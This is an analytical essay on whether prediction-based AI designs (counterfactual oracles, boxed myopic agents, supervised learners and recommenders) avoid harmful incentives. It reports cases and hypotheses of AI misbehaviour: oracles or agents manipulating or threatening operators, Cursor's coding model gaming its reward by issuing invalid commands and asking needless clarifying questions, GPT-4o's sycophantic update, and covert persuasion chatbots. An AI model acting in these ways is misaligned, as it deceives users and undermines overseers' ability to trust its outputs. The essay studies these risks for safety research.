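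The counterfactual oracle design closely resembles ordinary supervised learning. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* describes a system that alternates between "training" episodes, in which nobody sees the output, and "use" episodes, in which people see it but the system learns nothing. Dai (2019) explicitly equates the design with online supervised learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The labelled examples come from questions whose answers were erased before anyone saw them, so no answer can influence its own label, even though the system keeps learning after deployment.

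Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument applies to a system that maximises the reward they wrote down, and developers would still have to show that their trained system does so. Dai warns that training may instead produce a model that also tries to reduce its loss in future episodes. Such a model could have a reason to influence its readers.

### What people can ask a counterfactual oracle

The most important limit is that a machine must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if, when its answer is erased unread, somebody still tests the treatment and the result is recorded automatically. If the oracle is asked for a good research agenda or a fair constitution, there is no measured value to compare with its answer.

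People also have to accept an answer about a world in which they never received it. For the company above, the forecast of 6 is too low for an investor who wants to know what will actually happen. But this kind of answer is exactly right for a warning. Officials who ask how many people an epidemic will kill want to know how many will die if they do nothing, so that they can prevent those deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where people want predictions that they can make false by acting on them.

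Erasures also have drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 learning examples. When an erasure hides a warning, people must go without it. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The same problem arises if another laboratory runs its own oracle on the question. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw. With the squared-error score, the reward is never above zero, so an oracle that could affect the draw would do best to avoid erasure.

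*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the erasures occur only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to throw real answers away. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes the general strategy as hiding an incentive by having the system plan with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs do not affect some aspect of the user.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, for questions that need a human judge. It can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe, such as the names of research projects. People could fund both the project it chooses and one drawn at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turns out. Because people read every answer, the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same once they have heard it. It would work poorly for asking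 which share price will rise most if investors would buy whatever the oracle names.

### A reinforcement learner in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) reach a related result using reinforcement learning, which the prediction proposal leaves out. Their boxed myopic agent prints text on a screen for a human operator, who types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The computer and the operator are in a sealed room that no information leaves while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

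A "myopic" agent chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power outside the room is no use to it. This would make the agent an exception to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, even though it has a goal and pursues it well.

The agent has to learn what determines its reward, and it could arrive at either of two explanations. The reward could be whatever number the operator enters, or whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer holds, which somebody could change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever changed the cell this way, both explanations fit the agent's past observations equally well. But an agent that planned using the second explanation would have a reason to influence events outside the room.

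Cohen and colleagues handle this by penalising explanations for the memory they need to compute what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies an explanation's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. An explanation in which the outside world is frozen while the door is shut should need less memory than one that tracks distant events, so it is penalised less.

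They prove that a severe enough memory penalty makes it as close to certain as one likes that the agent will eventually stop having ambitions outside the room. As β approaches zero, which makes the penalty more severe, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a "benign" model, meaning one in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses actions for it.

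The safety theorem requires several assumptions:

- The true account of how the world produces the agent's observations and rewards is among the explanations it considers from the start.
- Any explanation that is sufficiently accurate but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- The room is sealed as described, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs with above-median results on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a proof of concept. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward. No one could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the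 entire world and many alternatives to it.

The agent can take on any task whose results an operator can judge, including the research agendas that a counterfactual oracle can't score. But it has an incentive to influence the operator, since a convincing wrong solution earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this a dangerous failure, because people who discover a fault can return and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. That is reasonable if faults show up before much depends on the proposal, but less reassuring if people have already carried out the plan on a large scale. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned that the agent might threaten the operator, but argue that the operator could defeat a threat about the outside world by leaving the room and doing nothing.

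### How much text can change a reader's mind

Restricting an oracle to answering questions offers little protection if its answers can make people do almost anything. Two studies from 2026 measured how much current AI systems can change people's minds through text. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the results don't show whether an oracle would try to do so without being told.

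Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments that tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online.

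In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus compared with the control group, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 percent. Among participants who rated the policy proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversation.

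The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words a message and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human length and speed, they no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). These findings count against the review premise wherever readers have only the text.

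In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had covert instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

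The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, the first of which was too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it do so. This rarity does not fully explain the weak effect, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

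Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and they kept the instruction restrained to avoid suspicion. Their result is good evidence that passing remarks in unrelated conversations have little effect. An oracle's users, however, raise the subject themselves and read the answer to decide what to do, so in that respect an oracle is more like the open conversation. A reviewer with time, independent data and a reason to be suspicious should be harder to sway than a survey participant, but neither study tested such a reviewer.

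## A theorem that learning from data is safe

Armstrong and O'Rourke needed erasures to stop an oracle's answers from affecting the data it learned from. Training a system on a fixed set of examples prevents this without any special design. In 2020 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this fact to prove that learning from data is safe, under their own definition of "safe". Their paper is the most explicit formal defence of the training premise.

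They start from the alignment problem, the gap between the goal designers give a system and what they want, and ask why so few people who build AI worry about it. Part of their answer is that the usual account covers too much. Suppose a company trains self-driving cars with a reward for safety, usefulness and comfort, and the cars drive exactly as intended. Professional drivers then lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. If a design is misaligned whenever something terrible follows from it, these cars are misaligned, and so is the combustion engine. A definition broad enough to include every technology can't help anyone choose between ways of building AI.

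### Strategic and agnostic harm

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of harm. Strategic harm occurs when a learner changes the world during optimisation because the change improves its score, as the cars did when they got rid of their passengers and drove along the highway empty. Agnostic harm occurs after an optimisation that leaves the world unchanged, either as a side effect or because someone misuses the product.

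The paper's example of an agnostic learner is Netflix's recommendation system. Netflix fitted the system to records of what people had watched, and binge viewing emerged only after the launch. The paper compares this with methane from cows, which contributes to climate change although farmers don't intend it to. The comparison assumes that the system learned from viewers it had not yet influenced, which stops being true once Netflix retrains it on data from people who have used it.

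### From two kinds of learning to a non-strategic learner

Learning from data means finding a function *f* with a low expected loss on pairs (*x*, *y*) that come independently from a fixed distribution *p*. In learning from experience, the world is in some state $s_i$ at each step *i*. The system receives an observation $o_i$ of that state and takes an action $a_i$ according to its policy π. The probability of a whole sequence is

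$$P_{\pi}=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P(s_i\mid \text{earlier states and actions})\;P(o_i\mid s_i)\;\pi(a_i\mid o_i)$$

Actions affect later states through the first factor, so what the system does at step 3 can change the state at step 4. Learning from data is a special case in which the first factor does not depend on earlier actions. The state is the pair (*x*, *y*), the observation is *x*, the action is the answer *f*(*x*), and the reward is minus the average loss.

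An alignment verifier is a function that takes a sequence of states and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 otherwise. A distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. If programmers could write such a verifier, they could solve the alignment problem by subtracting an enormous penalty from the reward whenever the verifier returned 0. But people usually have only an intuitive idea of what the verifier should reject.

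Under the older definition, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalise it, a reward is aligned only if every policy that comes close to maximising it produces a δ-aligned distribution in the real world. The unemployed drivers count against the cars under this definition. The new definition leaves them out by applying the test in a buffered environment, a second, simpler world such as a simulator. The system gets the same kinds of observations there and can take the same actions, but the states contain less information. A driving simulator might track the positions of cars and pedestrians but not how many taxi drivers have work.

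A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and the resulting policy gives a δ-aligned distribution in that environment. If the policy then does harm in the real world, the harm counts under this definition as a side effect or misuse.

### Why every function passes

According to Theorem 1, learning from data is non-strategic. The proof constructs a small, separate world from the training data. For the drug classifier, it works as follows.

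1. The buffered environment is the chemists' training set. At each step the environment draws one of its *m* examples at random, and the state is that molecule together with its label.
2. The classifier is the policy. It receives the molecule, and its action is the probability it returns. The reward is minus the loss, so earning the highest reward in this world is the same task as fitting the data.
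3. The next state is another random draw, and the classifier's answer has no influence on it. The probability of a sequence of states is therefore the product of the probabilities of the separate draws, and *f* does not appear in it:

$$P_f(\bar{s})=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i,y_i)$$

4. The verifier receives only the states. The probability that it returns 1 is therefore the same for every *f*. If the data were δ-aligned to begin with, they remain so whichever function the learner picks.

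A training set might contain four molecules, two of which work. Suppose one classifier gets all four right and another gets all four wrong. Each molecule comes up a quarter of the time with either classifier, so the verifier receives the same sequences and passes both.

The proof is correct, though its conclusion follows mostly from the definitions. The training premise requires data that the system's outputs do not affect, and the definition of learning from data already contains that requirement. The theorem is still useful because it shows where the requirement matters. If a system's answers alter the examples it later learns from, step 3 fails, and so does the rest of the proof.

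Step 4 depends on defining the verifier on states alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that they can do this without loss of generality. That is reasonable for most learning from experience, because actions leave traces in later states, and where they don't, designers can record each action in the next state. But recording the classifier's answers in the states would break this proof, because the distribution of states would then depend on *f*. The theorem's verifier doesn't receive the answers, so it can't reject a classifier that recommends poisons.

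### What the theorem leaves out

The classifier that got every molecule wrong is non-strategic, but using it would send useless molecules to clinical trials and hold back the ones that work. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about what a learner does to the world during training. Shalev-Shwartz's slide deck *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly* shortens the paper's result to "Learning from data --- safe". The theorem does not establish whether the finished product is accurate, what it does to society or what malicious users might do with it, though a reader could easily take the short version as a claim about the product.

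Theorem 1 also leaves open whether the learned function has goals. If training produced an inner goal-seeker that answered every training example correctly and began to manipulate its readers after release, the theorem would still hold, because it holds for every function. The later manipulation would count as agnostic harm under the formal definition, since training did not change the world. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe strategic harm as intentional and agnostic harm as unintentional, and this manipulation would be intentional. Their formal definition depends on when and where the harm appears, rather than on intent. It usually agrees with their informal description, but not in this case, which is the one that most worries critics of the goal premise.

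How likely such a function is remains a separate question. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests and keep pursuing them in situations outside their training. Their argument is partly about training with rewards, so it does not show that a pure predictor would acquire goals. But Theorem 1 gives no reason to think it wouldn't. The Scientist AI research programme has since tried to bound the danger by other means.

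Two of the three researchers now use a wider definition of the alignment problem that does apply to learning from data. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the problem as the gap between the true objective and the stand-in that training uses. For example, if all the cows in a training set stand in grassy fields, a cow detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand.

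Their more dangerous example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose a hazard appears in one of every 100,000 training examples. Model A gives a probability of 0.5 to the manoeuvre that avoids it, and Model B gives 0.99. The difference adds about 0.68 to A's loss on each hazard, but less than 0.00001 to its average loss. If A's loss on ordinary driving is lower than B's by 0.001, A has the lower average loss but is much more likely to hit something. The example involves no goals, and the model's outputs never affect the training data. Training can therefore select the more dangerous of two models even when the training premise holds perfectly.

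### Approving a simulator's output by hand

A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator influences the states that follow, so the argument for Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead have a person check the policy. Their human validator assumption is that someone who watches a sequence from the buffered environment can determine whether it is aligned.

Theorem 2 gives the number of sequences the person must watch. Suppose a share δ′ of the policy's sequences is harmful, and δ′ is larger than the share δ that people are willing to tolerate. The chance that *m* randomly drawn sequences are all harmless is (1 − δ′)^*m*. Because 1 − *x* is never larger than $e^{-x}$,

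$$(1-\delta')^m\le e^{-\delta' m}\le e^{-\delta m}$$

To keep this chance below ν, it is enough to take

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

For 95 percent confidence, ν is 0.05 and ln(1/ν) is about 3. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than 1 percent of sequences are harmful, a person must therefore approve about 300 sequences without rejecting any. The table lists the number of approvals needed for rarer harms and for higher confidence.

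| Harmful share to rule out | Approvals for 95% confidence | Approvals for 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 691 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6.9 million |

Extra confidence requires little additional review, but ruling out rare harm requires a lot. At a minute per sequence, one reviewer could approve 300 sequences in five hours. Three million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

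Here, "95 percent sure" means only that a policy above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer tests 1,000 versions of a policy, each with slightly more than 1 percent harmful sequences, about 49 will pass even though all are over the limit. A developer who keeps adjusting a policy until it passes therefore loses the guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a similar bound for a test in which evaluators draw requirements at random, such as stopping fully at stop signs, and they warn that passing does not give the probability that a system is acceptable. A policy within the limit can also fail. If half a percent of its sequences were harmful, at least one of the 300 tested would be rejected about 78 percent of the time.

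Even a limit of one in a million may be too loose for a widely used system. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that at this rate a model answering a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the same rate would produce about a thousand harmful outputs daily.

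Small tests do miss rare behaviour in practice. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with safety training. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer.

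They also reduced the number of samples needed by building a deliberately unsafe version of a model, drawing answers from it, and weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Both methods reduce the testing needed to estimate rare harm, but neither provides Theorem 2's guarantee, and both rely on automatic measures of harm instead of a person's judgement.

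The three researchers had been sceptical of sampling. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua called attempts to guarantee safety by counting miles "naive at best". Human driving causes about one fatality per million hours, and they wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimated that demonstrating this level of safety would take a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, and that engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Under Theorem 2's formula, 95 percent confidence would require three times as much driving.

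They had also explained why a simulator can't easily replace driving on real roads. Engineers might show that a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly, then change the policy. Once in 100 million times, the new policy makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator will miss that crash if it doesn't model how people react to the move. This seriously limits Theorem 2, because the theorem covers only the sequences that the simulator generates, and a reviewer can't reject a crash that the simulator leaves out.

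### Harm that a person does not recognise

Theorem 2 assumes that the reviewer never misses a harmful sequence. If reviewers catch only a share *r* of the harmful sequences they watch, each sequence has a smaller chance of exposing a bad policy, and the number needed rises to

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{r\,\delta}$$

For a limit of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, reviewers who catch half of the harmful sequences need about 600 approvals, and reviewers who catch a tenth need about 3,000. If they can't recognise a certain kind of harm, *r* is zero for that kind, and approvals provide no evidence about it, however many there are. The evidence from medicine and biology on how well people check real systems is mixed enough to need separate discussion.

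Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give counterexamples to their own assumption, including the chatbot that lowers its users' intelligence. A reviewer could miss this harm because the simulated world might have no variable for intelligence, even though its other variables reflect it indirectly. Their historical example is a theory that lead in pipes and dishes slowly weakened the minds of Rome's rulers and contributed to the empire's fall. Whether or not the theory is right, it describes a harm that people could live with for centuries without noticing.

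They call this "the matrix problem", after the film in which people do not know that their world is a simulation. They leave the question of when the assumption holds to future work, and expect that people can establish it only for narrow applications. Driving seems a better candidate than conversation, because its failures are easier to see. The assumption is close to the review premise, but it is easier to meet in one respect, because reviewers of a simulation can watch the consequences unfold, whereas readers of an oracle's answer have to predict them. It is harder to meet in another, because the theorem holds only if reviewers recognise every kind of harm that matters, including kinds nobody has thought of.

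### Improving a product on its users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry most about a company that releases a product trained on data, such as their chatbot, and then keeps improving it by reinforcement learning on its users, using a reward it might not disclose. They wrote in 2020 that this would require no scientific breakthrough, because the data, computing power and algorithms already existed.

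Theorem 1 covers such a product only until its release. After that, what a user types depends on what the chatbot has just told them, so the policy influences the states and the learner can get more reward by changing its users. Theorem 2 doesn't help, because there is no simulator. To collect sequences for a reviewer, the company would have to try the policy on real people, which could cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. The paper calls training by reinforcement in the real world categorically unsafe.

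Companies now train models on their users' responses in ways that come close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. The model learned to game the reward in at least two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written.

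Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed with real users than in a simulator, because people trying to get work done will object. Cursor did find and correct both problems. The argument is convincing for behaviour that gets in users' way, but much less so for behaviour they enjoy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using a new reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. It initially judged that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery, and that the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse.

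Neither case matches the scenario exactly, because both companies had used reinforcement learning before releasing their models, and OpenAI did not describe a system that learned continuously from live conversations. But OpenAI's reward was close to "make people happy", and its checks failed as the chatbot example would suggest. The update's results on the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the judgement of the users, whose approval was also part of what the training had rewarded.

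## Recommender systems and forecasts that change what they predict

The proof that learning from data is safe requires labels that stay the same whatever the system answers. A drug classifier meets this condition because chemistry determines its labels, but people react to predictions about themselves. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high default risk, the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments make default more likely. If the bank later retrains the model on its loan records, the model learns from defaults that it helped to cause.

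*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and calls predictions performative when they change the outcome they predict. Traffic forecasts, for instance, send drivers onto other roads, and crime forecasts send police to places where their presence may deter crime. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes the effect as common and says it occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people. That is slightly too strong, because a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't change the outcome, but developers usually build models to be used.

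### Retraining and fixed points

Ordinary supervised learning draws its examples from one distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. They call the model's expected loss on this distribution its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

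Here *Z* is an example, consisting of features and an outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, predictions can lower the risk either by fitting the outcomes better or by making the outcomes easier to predict.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each round fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

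During a round of retraining, the data do not respond to the new model, so retraining never rewards a model for changing the data. If a round returns the same model it started with, that model is "performatively stable". The equivalent for a single forecast is a fixed point, a forecast that proves correct after people hear it and act on it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. With one choice of numbers, announcing a probability *p* of heads makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*. If a model announces 0.70, the coin lands heads 74 percent of the time. After retraining, the model announces 0.74 and the coin lands heads 74.8 percent of the time. Further rounds bring the forecast to the fixed point at 0.75, where its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 is nearly seven points too high, since the coin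 then lands heads 76.7 percent of the time, but its expected squared error is lower, about 0.183, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond only mildly to the model. They also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. Some forecasting problems have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above one half. If distancing always works and infections always spread without it, every possible forecast is wrong.

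### The bank run

Other forecasts have several fixed points, and some may be much worse for people than others. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it announces 5 percent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it announces 99 percent, they rush to withdraw their money, and the run makes failure 99 percent likely. Both forecasts are accurate. The expected log loss of an accurate forecast *p* is

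$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is about 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the alarming one. As with the oracle scored on squared error, the more extreme outcome is easier to predict.

Whether this difference matters depends on how developers choose between models. The table compares a model that always announces 5 percent with one that always announces 99 percent. The past records come from similar banks whose depositors never saw a forecast, and 5 percent of those banks failed.

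| Forecast | Expected loss on past records | Expected loss after publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 4.38 | 0.06 |

Developers who fit a model to the records will reject the alarming forecast by a wide margin. But if they publish each model's forecasts in a different town and keep the model with the lower loss, they will choose the one that causes bank runs. This selection process favors that model even if neither model has a goal and nobody wants a run.

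Repeated retraining may end at the alarming forecast, although it does not favour it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives a bank-run example with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. By its formula, a forecast of 50 percent leads to a failure probability of 47.6 percent, and one of 70 percent leads to 71.8 percent. Retraining therefore moves towards 10 percent if it starts below 60 and towards 90 percent if it starts above, without searching for the more predictable outcome.

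Training a model to fit past records removes the reward for causing a run, but it does not determine what the model will do once people read its forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a model's own predictions never influenced its historical training data, so the data neither reward nor penalise the model for taking its influence into account. After release, the model might ignore its effect on readers, or it might look for a forecast that they will make true. In the paper's example, a model predicts a fall in share prices and so sets off a sell-off. Each investor does better by selling, even though they might all prefer prices to rise.

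*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this gap in historical data as one of four ways a system could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. The others are a model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score, a method of building models that does not rely on gradient updates, and selection among models by an algorithm or economic competition.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

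Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) directly tested the effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive to cause this shift "hidden" if the shift would improve performance but the learning algorithm behaves as if it would not.

In their test for supervised learning, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. Ignoring any effect the predictions have, the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 2 per step. One that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for B has a total of about 1.25, because its error on B rises slightly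 but its error on A falls to zero. A learner fails the test to the extent that it lowers its error this way.

Ordinary gradient training almost always passed, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and the trick increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop that selects among learners. It runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations the learners often failed, although the loss function was unchanged. A few learners happened to drift above 0.5 for B, benefited at later steps, and were copied.

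In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played a game against its own previous move, in which defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. The agent was meant to maximize only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated instead. This happened even when selection took place after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step and to be receiving the benefit. The incentive can also be revealed without an outer loop, since Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the test in 10 of 30 runs without one, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

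Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and its prediction determines which article appears at the top. Showing a user an article increases that user type's interest in the topic. User types that like what they see return more often, so they make up a growing share of the audience. The network can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, or by changing those tastes and losing the users who are hard to predict.

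They ran 20 trials of 20 networks each, with and without an outer loop that compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among networks more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive.

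The simulation shows that developers can change what a predictor learns to do without changing its loss function, so checking the loss alone would miss the problem. It does not show that real recommenders behave like the simulated one. Its designers built in the effects of articles on users, and the result held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than people's interests.

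Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the future easier to predict, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the selection. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the changes. The copies of the audience developed different tastes, so swapping moved a network away from the audience whose tastes it had learned.

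### From predicting clicks to keeping viewers

Real recommenders also learn from people whose behaviour they have influenced, and their developers have moved from predicting the next click towards longer-term results. Until 2012, YouTube's system selected videos mainly by the number of clicks they received. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, which announced the new system, compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it. YouTube made time watched the leading measure instead, and later said that views immediately fell by 20 percent.

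A model that predicts watch time can be trained by supervised learning. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one network picks candidate videos and another ranks them. According to *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025), the ranking model learned to tell watched videos from unwatched ones, with each watched video weighted by how long people had watched it. The model predicts from records, but those records came from viewers who had been choosing among the system's earlier recommendations.

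YouTube also asks people to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Satisfaction is probably a better target than clicks, but a system could still score well on it by changing what satisfies people.

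The larger change was the move to reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that YouTube used in production. It learns from logs of clicks and viewing time, which cover only videos that earlier versions of the recommender had chosen. The researchers correct for this by reweighting the logs. If the old system showed a video to 10 percent of certain viewers and the new one would show it to 30 percent, each logged result for that video counts three times as much. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that reinforcement learning can optimise engagement over the long term, whereas most recommenders estimate immediate engagement and ignore how recommendations affect later behaviour.

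Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page describes a further step on an unnamed platform with billions of users. Researchers looked for patterns of behaviour that predict whether people will visit more often within five months, then used those patterns as rewards. A system trained this way gets more reward by changing how often people come back. That is the system's purpose for a company, and it may often be good for users too, but such a system is the opposite of a predictor whose reward does not depend on its effects on the world.

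The move to reinforcement learning did not require training on live users. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) has no access to its environment and learns entirely from logs that another policy produced. Yet its objective is the total reward over a whole session under its own recommendations. Training uses these fixed logs to estimate how people would respond to the new system, and rewards it for those responses. The training premise therefore also requires an objective that rewards only matching recorded answers, not the consequences of giving them.

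It is harder to establish whether these systems change people's preferences in practice. YouTube says that recent independent papers find that its recommendations do not steer viewers towards extreme content, and that people's political viewing reflects preferences visible across their other online habits. It also reports that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos, which counts against the idea that maximising engagement always favours sensational material. But YouTube has an interest in the answer, and extremism is only one way preferences could change. Under the incentive in the news simulation, a system would do just as well if its audience came to want only cooking videos.

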